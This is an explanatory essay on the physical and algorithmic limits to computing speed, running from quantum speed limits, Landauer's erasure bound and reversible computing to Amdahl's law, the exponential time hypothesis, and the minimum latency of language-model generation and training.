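The Margolus–Levitin proof assumes that the forces on the system stay constant. *A Margolus-Levitin speed limit for observables* (Nasr, 2026) points out that the proof can fail when an outside signal changes those forces during the operation. Real gates use such signals, but the femtosecond figure still holds because the Mandelstam–Tamm bound applies to these systems if the energy spread is averaged over the operation. The spread is at most half the distance between the highest and lowest energies. If no level lies more than 2 electronvolts above the lowest, the spread can't exceed 1 electronvolt, and the minimum time is again about one femtosecond.

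Some machines already run close to the speed limit for their energy, but they aren't fast. In *Energy Inference of Black-Box Quantum Computers Using Quantum Speed Limit*, Ishida and Hasegawa (2025) timed the gates of an IBM quantum processor over the internet. The service reported times only in seconds, so they built circuits that repeated one gate up to half a million times, ran each circuit a thousand times, and calculated the time per gate from how the total time grew with the number of gates. Flipping a quantum bit took 32 nanoseconds. The quantum speed limit implies that a flip this fast requires at least 5.2 × 10⁻²⁷ joules, and typical control energies in such devices are between about 3 × 10⁻²⁷ and 3 × 10⁻²⁶ joules. The chip therefore seems to run within a factor of ten of the limit, although a desktop processor could do about 180 additions in sequence in the same 32 nanoseconds.

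Silicon gates use far more energy than quantum mechanics requires for their speed. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a transistor of the 5-nanometre generation turns about 10⁻¹⁶ joules into heat per operation. A quantum system with that much energy could change state in less than two attoseconds (thousandths of a femtosecond), while the gates in the earlier examples take 10 picoseconds, about six million times as long. Silicon gates are slow because each has to move a great many electrons to change one bit.

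### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd calculated how fast a computer could run without the cap that chemical bonds impose. He imagined a one-kilogram, one-litre computer that puts all of its energy into computing, including the energy equivalent of its mass. By E = mc², that is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and dividing by h/4 gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

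The figure of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second is the computer's total throughput, and it doesn't depend on how many parts the computer has. If a designer divides the energy among a million gates instead of one, each gate runs at a millionth of the speed and the total stays the same.

Lloyd estimates that a litre holding that much energy could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits, as a plasma at more than half a billion degrees. Divided among these bits, the machine's total of roughly 10⁵⁰ operations per second comes to about 10¹⁹ per bit, which is still 10,000 times the rate for ordinary matter. The distance signals must travel slows the machine much more. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross ten centimetres, and each bit could flip about ten billion times in that time. A calculation that had to send a single signal across the machine would take about as long as two additions on a current desktop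 processor.

The machine would have to be smaller to do better at calculations in which each step depends on the last. In Lloyd's extreme case, the kilogram is compressed into a black hole with a radius of about 10⁻²⁷ metres. It would hold about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits and perform the same total number of operations per second, but each bit would flip in less than 10⁻³⁴ seconds, roughly the time a signal needs to get around the hole. The black hole would evaporate after about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Nobody knows whether it could compute at all, because answering that requires a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists don't yet have.

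Heat is a problem even for the one-litre version. Correcting an error means erasing the faulty information and sending it out of the machine. Lloyd calculates that the machine's surface could radiate this information away fast enough only if fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong. Even at that error rate, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts would have to flow through the machine, roughly the Sun's power output. He takes this as a sign that a real machine would have to run well below the maximum speed.

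Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second if it stored a bit on each of its 10²⁵ atomic nuclei and operated on each bit 10¹⁵ times a second. The time one calculation takes depends only on the rate per bit.

### Jordan's objection

All these figures count one operation for each change to a distinguishable state. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a way to carry out any number of gates while passing through only about three such states. The review *100±Δt Years of Quantum Uncertainty* (2026) notes that Margolus and Levitin themselves had read their bound as a maximum number of gate operations per second, which seems natural because a gate that flips a bit does produce a distinguishable state.

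The construction builds on an idea of Richard Feynman's. Suppose a computation consists of G gates in a fixed order. Besides the bits it works on, the machine has a row of clock bits, exactly one of which is 1. The position of this 1 records how many gates the machine has applied. Fixed interactions between neighbouring bits let the 1 hop along the row without anything outside driving it. When it hops forward from position 6 to position 7, the machine applies gate 7, and when it hops back, the machine undoes gate 7. The 1 moves like a particle along a track, and the computation is finished when it reaches the end.

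A quantum particle doesn't need a definite position. If it starts in a narrow region, each hop takes the machine to a nearly orthogonal state, and the usual count of operations applies. Jordan instead spreads the particle over a stretch of about G positions. When this broad wave moves by one position, it still overlaps almost entirely with its previous position, so the machine's state hardly changes.

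This looks like cheating, because a wave that covers G positions seems to start with some of the gates already done. Jordan avoids the problem by adding about G gates that do nothing at each end of the track. The wave begins entirely on the first set of idle gates, passes over the real ones and ends on the last set. It has then moved through about three distinguishable states, whether G is a thousand or a trillion. (In one worked example, with somewhat longer idle stretches, a measurement at the end finds the finished answer at least 88 percent of the time.)

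A broad, slow wave also has very little energy, so the number of gates per second, divided by either the mean energy or the energy spread, grows in proportion to G, without limit. The gates still act in order, even though the time at which each one acts is very uncertain, because the uncertainties are linked. Gate 7, for example, always acts after gate 6.

Jordan's result concerns the ratio of speed to energy. If the interactions between bits have a fixed strength, the machine doesn't get faster as G grows. In the first version of the construction, the gate rate falls as 1/G and the energy falls as 1/G². In the second, the gate rate stays constant while the spread in energy falls as 1/G. Increasing the gate rate without limit at a fixed energy would require ever stronger interactions, and Jordan leaves open whether any design can avoid this.

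Jordan thinks the universe probably doesn't allow unlimited computing speed, but concludes that proving this requires more than a limit on energy. It would help to assume a maximum density of bits and a maximum signal speed. A gate that acts on two neighbouring bits would then take at least as long as a signal needs to travel between them, which is the light-speed bound again. Sandberg puts this time at 1.2 attoseconds for neighbouring atoms in diamond, the smallest gate that ordinary matter could provide.

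The objection seriously weakens the case for Lloyd's 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ as a strict maximum for all kinds of computing, but it matters less for the femtosecond estimate. A single bit that flips from a definite 0 to a definite 1 must still obey the speed limit, and so must a whole computation that ends in a state distinguishable from its starting state. In ordinary matter, the interactions between atoms are also limited to roughly the same few electronvolts as the bonds. One femtosecond per gate is therefore a well-supported estimate, but nobody has derived it from energy alone.

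Recent papers mostly state assumptions that are compatible with Jordan's result. Nasr accepts that mean energy doesn't limit computing speed, and instead proves a limit on how fast the average value of a measured quantity can change. For small changes, halving the change reduces the required product of energy and time to a quarter. A device could exploit this by changing its output only slightly, but then a single measurement couldn't reliably distinguish the new value from the old one. Reilly and Lloyd still allow at most 4Et/h operations in a time t, but derive this limit for operations that can flip a bit.

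Woods (2024), in *Quantum Frequential Computing*, studies how a machine's power supply limits the rate at which it can apply gates one after another. He assumes that each gate leads to an orthogonal state, which Jordan's machine avoids. If the part that controls the gates behaves classically, the gate rate grows at most with the square root of the power, so doubling the speed takes at least four times the power. If the control part uses special quantum states, the rate can grow almost in proportion to the power, even when the program and its data are entirely classical. This would shorten a single calculation as well as raise throughput. The result is theoretical and describes scaling at high power, and Woods expects that building such a machine would be a large engineering challenge.

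### The heat of erasing a bit

In 1961, Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing a bit must release heat. The least amount is:

*heat per erased bit ≥ kT ln 2*

Here T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy. At room temperature, the Landauer limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.018 electronvolts.

Erasing information produces heat because the basic laws of physics never merge two different states into one. An AND gate outputs 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so a machine that keeps only the output can no longer tell which pair it had. Because physics keeps those cases distinct, the information the machine loses ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. A few philosophers of physics have called this argument circular, but experiments since 2012 agree with it. In 2016, for example, researchers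 measured 4.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules when they flipped a bit stored in a tiny magnet, 44 percent above the theoretical minimum.

Landauer's formula does not include time. Its energy, 0.018 electronvolts, is what the machine loses as heat when it erases a bit. The energy in the quantum speed limit is what a system has while it changes, and the system may pass it on afterwards. A bit can have far more energy than it loses, so the 58 femtoseconds found by putting 0.018 electronvolts into the speed limit is not a minimum time for erasing it.

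Because a chip can only be cooled so fast, the Landauer limit also limits its speed. A chip that can shed 130 watts of heat, the figure given earlier for air cooling, can erase at most 130 / (2.9 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 4.5 × 10²² bits per second. If a billion of its gates each erased one bit per tick, it could tick at most 45 trillion times a second. At the 10⁻¹⁶ joules a recent transistor uses per operation, the maximum falls to 1.3 billion ticks a second, which is about how fast large AI chips run.

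Landauer's limit restricts throughput. A machine that adds two 64-bit numbers and keeps only the sum loses about 64 bits of information, so each addition releases at least 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules of heat. At 130 watts, the machine can do at most 7 × 10²⁰ additions per second. The limit doesn't prevent a single addition from finishing in a femtosecond, provided the machine does few enough of them.

Speed does enter in another way, because a machine reaches the Landauer limit only if it erases infinitely slowly. Karel Proesmans, Jannik Ehrich and John Bechhoefer showed in 2020 that erasing a bit in a time τ takes extra work, and that the extra grows in proportion to 1/τ:

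*heat per erased bit ≈ kT ln 2 + A/τ*

The constant A depends on the device. Suppose, for example, that the extra heat equals the Landauer limit when an erasure takes one nanosecond, so the total heat is twice the limit. An erasure in one picosecond would then release 1,001 times the limit. A device that erased bits back to back would also erase a thousand times as many bits per second, so its power would rise by a factor of about 500,000. For fast erasure, power grows with the square of the speed.

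### Why reversible computers are slow

Landauer's argument applies only to operations that lose information. A NOT gate loses none, because its output determines its input. In 1973, Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation using only operations that lose no information, so no calculation has to release a minimum amount of heat.

The Toffoli gate can compute an AND without losing information. It has three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two, which are still available. A long calculation would leave many intermediate bits, and erasing them would release the heat after all. Bennett's solution is to copy the answer and then run the calculation backwards, which returns every intermediate bit to its starting value.

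Avoiding erasure removes the Landauer minimum, but a real circuit also loses energy whenever current flows through a resistance. This is why reversible computers have to run slowly. An ordinary gate connects its output to the full supply voltage all at once, so a large current flows and about CV² of energy turns into heat. If the supply voltage instead rises gradually along with the output, only a small voltage drives the current at any moment. When the voltage takes a time t to rise, the heat from charging and draining together is about:

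*heat ≈ 2 × (RC/t) × CV²*

Here R is the resistance of the path and C is the capacitance of the output. With an RC of 10 picoseconds and a rise time of one nanosecond, the heat is 2 percent of CV². The supply recovers the rest of the energy when the output discharges, if the circuit can store and reuse it. Doubling the rise time halves the heat.

Slowing gates in this way makes a single calculation take many times as long, but it can increase total throughput for a given amount of cooling. A gate that runs at half the speed releases half the heat per operation and does half as many operations per second, so it needs only a quarter of the cooling. Four such gates produce as much heat as one gate at full speed and together do twice as many operations. A designer with plenty of space and many independent calculations could keep using more, slower gates until leakage or the cost of the hardware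 outweighed the benefit.

Noise sets another limit, because even a reversible computer makes errors, and correcting them means erasing the information about what went wrong. Reilly and Lloyd conclude that the energy required therefore grows in proportion to the length of the calculation. This energy is small if errors are rare. With one error per million steps, correcting a trillion-step calculation means erasing at least about 21 million bits, whereas an ordinary computer that lost one bit at every step would erase a trillion.

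### How far away the floor is

Of these limits, only the quantum speed limit and the speed of light constrain how long a single addition takes. The table compares a current desktop processor with several minimum times for ordinary matter. Some of these minimums rest on more assumptions than others.

| Time for a 64-bit addition | Assumption | Times shorter than today |
|---|---|---|
| 175 picoseconds | A current 5.7-gigahertz processor | |
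| 14 femtoseconds | 14 levels of gates, each taking one femtosecond | 12,500 |
| 7 femtoseconds | 7 levels, the fewest possible with two-input gates | 25,000 |
| 1 femtosecond | The whole addition is a single change at 1 electronvolt | 175,000 |
| 0.01 femtoseconds | Only the speed of light and one bit per cubic nanometre | 17 million |

The 14-femtosecond row is the most realistic target, though still a remote one. It leaves out wire delay, and a signal at the speed of light would take about 50 femtoseconds to cross the adder in the earlier example, so the adder would also have to be much smaller. Reaching the 1-femtosecond row would require something like Jordan's construction, in which many gates act within a single distinguishable change.

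When their paper came out in 2009, Levitin and Toffoli also estimated when computers would reach the quantum limit. Schenkman quotes Levitin as saying it would take 75 to 80 years, or until the 2080s, if Moore's law held. They had calculated that a perfect quantum computer would do ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) times as many operations per second as the fastest processor of the time, using the same energy. That is about 53 doublings, so the forecast assumes one roughly every year and a half.

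Aaronson thought this estimate extremely optimistic and gave Moore's law no more than another 20 years, until about 2029. He was estimating when progress would stall, not when computers would reach the limit. If progress stalls first, they may never reach it.

The forecast also concerns operations per second for a given energy, which designers can improve without making any single operation faster. The time for one addition halved every three years between 1946 and 2004 but has fallen much more slowly since. If the earlier pace had continued, it would reach 14 femtoseconds in the late 2040s. At the average pace since 2004, reaching that speed would take about another 500 years.

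## How far faster steps shorten a whole task

An addition that took 14 femtoseconds would be 12,500 times as fast as one on a current desktop processor. Most programs would speed up far less, because they also fetch data, wait for disks and networks, and do other work besides arithmetic.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a program takes 100 seconds, of which arithmetic takes 20 and everything else takes 80. If arithmetic becomes twice as fast, the program takes 90 seconds, and if arithmetic becomes ten times as fast, it takes 82. If arithmetic were instantaneous, the program would still take 80 seconds, so it would run only 1.25 times as fast as before.

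In general, if a fraction p of the time goes to the part that improves, and that part becomes s times as fast, then:

*speedup of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

The speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − p), however large s becomes. This limit is called Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share.

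| Share of time spent on arithmetic | Arithmetic 10 times as fast | 12,500 times as fast | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90 percent | 5.3 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 99 percent | 9.2 | 99 | 100 |

In the first row, making arithmetic ten times faster already gives nearly all of the possible gain. Arithmetic then takes 2 of the 82 seconds, so a designer who wants a faster program has to work on the other 80.

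John Gustafson, another computer scientist, objected in 1988 that people usually use a better machine to run a bigger job in the same time rather than to finish the same job sooner. A weather service, for example, divides its map into smaller squares. His argument is a good reason to buy more processors, but it concerns throughput rather than latency.

### Two critical paths

Whether extra processors or faster steps help more depends on the critical path. Adding up a million numbers takes 999,999 additions in any order. One adder doing them one after another, at 0.175 nanoseconds each, takes 175 microseconds. Half a million adders could instead add the numbers in pairs, then add the half million results in pairs, and so on until one number is left. This takes 20 rounds, or 3.5 nanoseconds, not counting the time the partial sums take to travel. The number of additions is the same, but the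 critical path has shrunk from 999,999 additions to 20. In general, N numbers take about log₂ N rounds.

Sandberg contrasts this with the three-body problem of predicting how three bodies, such as stars, move under each other's gravity. A program usually works in small steps, each time calculating the forces from the current positions and then moving each body a little way. Three processors could each take one pair of bodies, but a fourth would help little, and step 1,000 can't start until step 999 has produced the positions.

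Simulating three bodies for a million years in one-hour steps takes about 8.8 billion steps. If the longest chain of operations within a step takes 20 nanoseconds, the simulation takes about three minutes, however many processors are available. Faster gates would shorten this time proportionally, because the bodies' positions fit in registers and the program rarely has to fetch data from memory. If every operation became 12,500 times as fast, the simulation would take 14 milliseconds.

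Sometimes a problem takes a long chain of steps only because of the method used to solve it. Kepler's laws describe how two bodies orbit each other, so a program can calculate their positions on any date almost directly. For three bodies, there is no general shortcut of this kind that is practical to use.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) defines precisely what it means for a problem to have no shortcut. It calls a problem parallel if, for an input of size N, circuits can solve it with a depth that grows no faster than a power of log N and a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of N. Any other problem is inherently serial. One of the paper's examples is predicting the motion of many particles. Billiard balls that bounce off each other and off walls can imitate any computer, so a fast parallel method for predicting their motion would also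 be a fast parallel method for running any program. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

Liu and colleagues point out two limits to their argument. It is about the hardest cases, so a parallel method may still handle most cases that come up in practice. An approximate answer may also be good enough and easier to calculate in parallel. They still think AI needs faster processors with lower latency, as well as more of them.

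Most real programs lie between the two extremes. *MSTAR* (2020) describes a program that simulates many bodies under gravity and divides the force calculation among processors. In its tests, the speedup levelled off at about one processor for every five bodies. The whole program fell behind the ideal speedup sooner than the force calculation did, because some other parts were hard to divide.

### Searches that double with every bit

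Some problems have a short critical path but need an enormous amount of work. For example, a lock with n switches might open for only one of its 2ⁿ settings, and a machine may have to try them all. At a billion settings a second, it can try every setting of 54 switches in a year. A machine twice as fast can handle 55, because the extra switch doubles the number of settings. Two of the original machines could also handle 55, since each could try half of the settings.

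The table shows how much larger a problem a faster machine can solve in the same time. Both speedups are measured from today's additions, one to the 14-femtosecond addition and the other to the minimum time set by the speed of light.

| Steps for a problem of size n | 12,500 times as fast | 17 million times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| n | 12,500 times as large | 17 million times as large |
| n² | 112 times as large | 4,100 times as large |
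| n³ | 23 times as large | 260 times as large |
| 2ⁿ | 13 or 14 more than before | 24 more than before |

Sceptics about AI have relied heavily on the last row in their arguments. In Mind Matters' *Moore or Less*, the engineer Robert Marks imagines a computer that needs a year to search all the settings of 100,000 bits. Doubling its speed forty times makes it about a trillion times as fast, but it can still search only 100,040 bits in a year. Marks concludes that faster computers help only marginally with AI methods that rely on search, and he counts neural network training among them.

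The arithmetic is right, but the example makes the gain look smaller than it is. No computer could search all the settings of 100,000 bits in a year. For a search that a real machine can finish, such as the one with 54 switches, 40 more switches is a large increase. The example also doesn't describe training a neural network, which changes the network's numbers little by little in whichever direction reduces the errors, instead of trying every setting.

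*Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes nearly every step of a broader argument, which it reconstructs from the writings of the technologists Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold. The argument is that most tasks that call for intelligence are hard in the same way as these searches, so a better machine can solve only slightly larger cases, which bring only slightly larger rewards. The essay's most practical reply is that people seldom need a perfect answer to the hardest case. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is a standard hard problem, yet programs have found exact solutions for as many as 85,900 cities. For 1,904,711 cities, a program found a route within 0.05 percent of the shortest length.

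I think the sceptics mistakenly treat most useful problem-solving as exhaustive search, though they are right about what faster hardware adds to such a search.

### The exponential time hypothesis

In October 2026 an AI model's work on the satisfiability problem changed part of this account. The problem is to decide whether n variables, each true or false, can be set to meet every condition in a list. A condition might be "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". When each condition mentions at most three variables, the problem is called 3-SAT.

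Trying every setting of n variables takes 2ⁿ steps. According to Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, an algorithm from 1985 needs only about 1.618ⁿ, so doubling the machine's speed lets it handle about 1.44 more variables in the same time, instead of one more. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, stated that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero. If so, no algorithm could gain more than about 1/c variables from a doubling of speed.

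On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic published a proof of its own. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by Lance Fortnow, gives the new running time for n variables and m conditions:

*(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n)*

The O( ) stands for constant factors. The time still grows enormously, but the exponent now grows a little more slowly than n. As problems get larger, the number of variables added by each doubling of speed therefore eventually exceeds any fixed number.

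"Large enough" means very large here. If the constant in the exponent were 1, the exponent for a billion variables would be about 0.9n, not much below the n for trying every setting. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every setting on any problem with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions. The observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so no computer could store a problem on which this algorithm saves any time. A later algorithm may have a lower threshold.

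The result doesn't speed up many other hard problems. Fortnow notes that it gives no faster way to find the shortest route through n cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. The best exact methods for it still take roughly 2ⁿ steps. No one knows whether 3-SAT has an algorithm whose time grows only as a power of the number of variables, which would settle P versus NP.

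Faster hardware can't make up for having to try every setting of a problem's variables. If Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, at 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, had run since the Big Bang, it would have done about 2²²⁷ operations, enough to try every setting of 227 variables. Ordinary computers solve some planning problems with millions of variables, because those problems have regularities that let a program rule out huge numbers of settings at once. Sandberg mentions circuit design and automatic theorem proving as other uses of such programs. They are fast on many practical cases but not all.

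### One token at a time

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Every token depends on the ones before it, so the model can't simply write the thousandth token at the same time as the first. To choose a token, the chip combines the text so far with the model's weights, the billions of numbers that the model learned in training. Most AI chips can't hold all the weights next to their arithmetic circuits, so they read them from separate memory chips again for every token. This gives a minimum time:

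*time per token ≥ size of the weights / memory bandwidth*

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that the chip can read from memory per second. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) considers a model with 7 billion weights of two bytes each, or 14 gigabytes. The chip must read all the weights for each token, which takes about 7 milliseconds on Nvidia's A100 at 2,039 gigabytes a second, so one user gets at most about 145 tokens a second.

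Generating one token takes about 14 billion arithmetic operations, two for each weight. At its peak rate of 312 trillion operations a second, the A100 can do them in 45 microseconds, less than one percent of the time it spends reading the weights. The chip can also do most of the arithmetic while it reads, so instantaneous arithmetic would make almost no difference to the speed of a single conversation.

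Storing each weight in fewer bits helps more. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) says a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. This reduction cuts the minimum time to a quarter. Many large models also use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, uses 49 billion out of 1.6 trillion, and *deepseek v4 pro gets refreshed* lists its speed as 78 tokens a second.

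The formula gives a minimum, and real chips can do much worse. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models of 7 to 8 billion weights on four Nvidia chips whose bandwidths differ by more than a factor of ten. For a single user, the more bandwidth a chip had, the more expensive its tokens were.

Several chips can divide the weights among them and read their shares at the same time. But in each layer, one of the stages through which a model processes its text, the chips have to wait several times to combine their results. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, add this waiting time to the reading time. They assume three waits per layer, each lasting 1.5 microseconds in a large system. Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, has 126 layers, so the waits add up to 0.57 milliseconds per token.

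On 128 chips, their calculation gives at most 776 tokens a second for one user, or 1.29 milliseconds per token. Amdahl's law limits the gain from faster memory just as it limits the gain from faster arithmetic. Even infinitely fast memory would leave the 0.57 milliseconds of waiting, which limits the speed to about 1,760 tokens a second.

The same 128 chips could produce 337,000 tokens a second in total by serving many users at once, because they can read a weight once and use it for everyone. Each user would then get only 28 tokens a second. Companies that sell access to a model have to choose between latency and throughput, and most don't choose the lowest latency.

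### The fastest generation speeds

The fastest systems avoid reading weights from separate memory chips.

| System | Model | Tokens per second for one user | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular coding agents, 2026 | Various | About 60 | 17 milliseconds |
| Cerebras, August 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,800 | 0.56 milliseconds |
| Nvidia Groq 3 LPX, 2026 | Gemma 4 31B | 3,431 | 0.29 milliseconds |
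| Taalas HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 17,000 | 0.06 milliseconds |

*Cerebras Inference* (Willison, 2024) reports that Cerebras makes a chip 57 times the size of an Nvidia H100, with 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX spreads a model's weights over 256 smaller chips, with 128 gigabytes of on-chip memory in total. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured the Groq system at 3,431 tokens a second with a 100,000-token input. In Nvidia's own test on coding questions, the median was 4,767 tokens a second.

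With so many chips, coordination time matters most. NVIDIA explains that software schedules every transfer between chips in advance, down to the clock cycle. A chip can send a result as soon as it is ready, without first checking whether the receiver is free, and the receiver can use the result in the cycle it arrives.

The startup Taalas builds the weights of one model into the circuits of its chip, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. By the company's own measurement, the chip produces 17,000 tokens a second, more than nine times the speed Cerebras reached on the same model in 2024. But the model is small, and the chip can't switch to a different one.

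Even at that speed, a token takes 59 microseconds, enough time for a desktop processor to do more than 300,000 additions in a row. Davies and colleagues expected hardware to reach 2,000 tokens a second for large models without much trouble, but thought that 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter inputs or new algorithms. The HC1 is consistent with this because its model is small, with only 8 billion weights.

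One such algorithm is already in use. A small, fast model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks all of the guesses together. It keeps the guesses before the first mistake and continues from there. When the guesses are good, the large model needs fewer rounds to write the same text. One limit, which Liu and colleagues point out, is that a model does only a fixed number of steps in a row for each token, so a calculation that needs a longer chain has to extend over many tokens.

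Faster writing shortens only the part of a task spent writing. A coding agent needs 50 seconds to write 5,000 tokens at 100 tokens a second, and about 1.5 seconds at 3,431 tokens a second. If it also has to wait 50 seconds for its tests to run, the whole task drops from 100 seconds to 51.5, which is nearly twice as fast.

### The shortest possible training run

Training also has a critical path. A model starts with random weights. The chips run a batch of text through it, work out how each weight should change to predict that text better, and update the weights. The next update has to start from the new weights, so two updates can't happen at the same time. Within each update, the calculation goes through the layers in order and then in reverse.

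Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, derive a minimum from this:

*shortest training time = 4 × L × t × (D / b)*

Here L is the number of layers, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and b is the number of tokens in a batch, so D/b is the number of updates. The minimum time for one matrix multiplication, including the exchange of results between chips, is t. The factor of four comes from the multiplications each layer needs, two in a row in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

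Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that an A100 takes at least 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication, however small the matrices. Allowing for the network as well, they set the minimum at 9 microseconds. A model with 100 layers then needs at least 3.6 milliseconds per update. Training it on 15 trillion tokens, in batches of 4 million, takes 3.75 million updates, or at least 3.75 hours. Large training runs last weeks or months, so the number of chips limits them today, not this minimum.

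Larger models come closer to this limit because they need more text. By a common rule of thumb, a model should train on about 20 tokens per weight. About 2.2 billion updates of 3.6 milliseconds each fit in three months, enough to train a model with about 430 trillion weights. The training would take about 2 × 10³¹ operations, and on these assumptions, no number of chips could finish a larger run in three months. Chips would start to lose much of their time to moving data in far smaller runs, at around 2 × 10²⁸ operations.

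The largest possible run is inversely proportional to the square of the latency, so cutting the latency to a tenth would allow a run a hundred times as large. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that engineers can cut it further without a very different technology. Faster arithmetic would help little, because most of the 9-microsecond latency comes from starting each calculation and passing results between chips.

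Larger batches would reduce the number of updates. A batch works somewhat like an opinion poll, in that more text gives a more precise estimate of how the weights should change. Once the estimate is precise enough, more text adds little. One formula that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use for the progress made in one update is:

*progress = greatest possible progress / (1 + B/b)*

At the critical batch size, B, each update makes half of the greatest possible progress, so even an infinitely large batch could only halve the number of updates.

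The number of updates depends heavily on how fast B grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows with the sixth root of the computation used in training. Under the rule of 20 tokens per weight, a thousand times as much text would then take a hundred times as many updates. Researchers at DeepSeek found faster growth, close to the cube root, which would mean only about ten times as many updates for the same increase in text. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's most optimistic case, the three-month limit rises to 3 × 10³⁶ operations, and a run of that size would use more energy than the world consumes in a year.

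Later work supports the existence of a minimum number of updates but makes the exact number less certain. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studies models that produce text by gradually cleaning up noise. It finds that a model of a given size needs a minimum number of updates to reach a given quality, however large the batch. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) describes sharply diminishing returns beyond the critical batch size, which rises mostly with the amount of training text. But *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) finds that the original formula relating text to updates fails under a newer way of adjusting the size of each update during training, and proposes a replacement.

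Developers already use batches much larger than 4 million tokens. *LIBRA* (2026) reports that Llama 3's batches grew from 4 million to 16 million tokens during training, and MiniMax-01's from 16 million to 128 million. Batches of 128 million tokens would cut the minimum time by a factor of 32 if they worked equally well throughout a run, but they probably don't, because the useful batch size is smaller early in training. In one experiment that *LIBRA* cites, increasing the batch size during training cut the number of updates by 43 percent without making the model worse.

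A shortage of new text could instead favor smaller batches. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained models on many passes over the same billion tokens and found that smaller batches worked better than in ordinary training. Even with a fixed deadline, a smaller batch on fewer chips could produce a better model than a larger batch on more chips.

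## Whether faster calculation makes a machine more intelligent

A machine that becomes ten times as fast can answer a question in a tenth of the time, or take the same time and do ten times as many steps. Only the second use can change the answer, and it improves the answer only if the extra steps are useful.

### The same answer sooner

Getting the same answer sooner can make it much more useful. *Agent Design Space*, a textbook chapter on AI, points out that it may not help to spend ten minutes working out what the best thing to do was ten minutes ago. Sandberg gives the example of weather forecasts, which are useful if they take hours to calculate but worthless if they take years. Japan's earthquake warning system can stop trains before the shaking reaches them, but only because detection, transmission and reaction are all fast enough.

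Speed can also make a simple rule work. A helmsman who reacts too slowly turns too far each time, so the boat swings from side to side. Another who follows the same rule but reacts faster keeps the boat on a straight course, and an onlooker might think the faster one more skilful.

Sandberg relays the philosopher Nick Bostrom's way of valuing such gains. A discovery is worth what people gain by having the solution earlier than they otherwise would, which may be much less than the solution itself is worth. If a fast computer finds a drug in 2030 that slower ones would have found in 2032, the benefit of its speed is having the drug two years earlier.

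### Speeding up the agent, its surroundings or both

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) examines how extra computing power affects an agent, meaning anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. The effect depends on what the extra power speeds up.

| What becomes faster | What changes for the agent | Effect on its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and surroundings equally | Nothing, unless it can see an outside clock | None |
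| Only the agent | It can think more between one event and the next | Better reasoned, up to a point |
| Only the surroundings | It receives more information per decision | Better informed, if it can keep up |

The top row describes a simulated town on a computer that becomes twice as fast. The inhabitants think twice as fast, but their sun also rises twice as often, so they notice no change. If they could see the real world, it would seem to run at half speed. People outside would see the inhabitants make twice as many decisions per hour, each as good as before.

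When only the agent becomes faster, it can think more about each observation. Hutter expects this to improve its decisions but suspects a limit, because there may be only so much to conclude from limited information, however much the agent thinks about it.

Speeding up only the surroundings has the same effect as slowing the agent down. Hutter compares this to working with slow colleagues who start to answer promptly. The agent learns more before each decision, but with fixed computing power it can search through only a limited amount of information.

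What matters in all three cases is how much thinking fits between events:

*steps per decision = steps per second × seconds until the situation changes*

If the agent and its surroundings both become ten times as fast, the first factor rises tenfold, the second falls to a tenth, and their product stays the same.

Extra computing power can also be used to run more agents instead of faster ones. This raises throughput, and Hutter expects a larger society to produce more inventions per year. But he sees no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the result is.

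### A dog's mind at high speed

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge, a science-fiction writer and computer scientist, asks readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He calls a human-level mind that only runs faster "weakly superhuman". A strongly superhuman mind would differ from a human one in more than speed.

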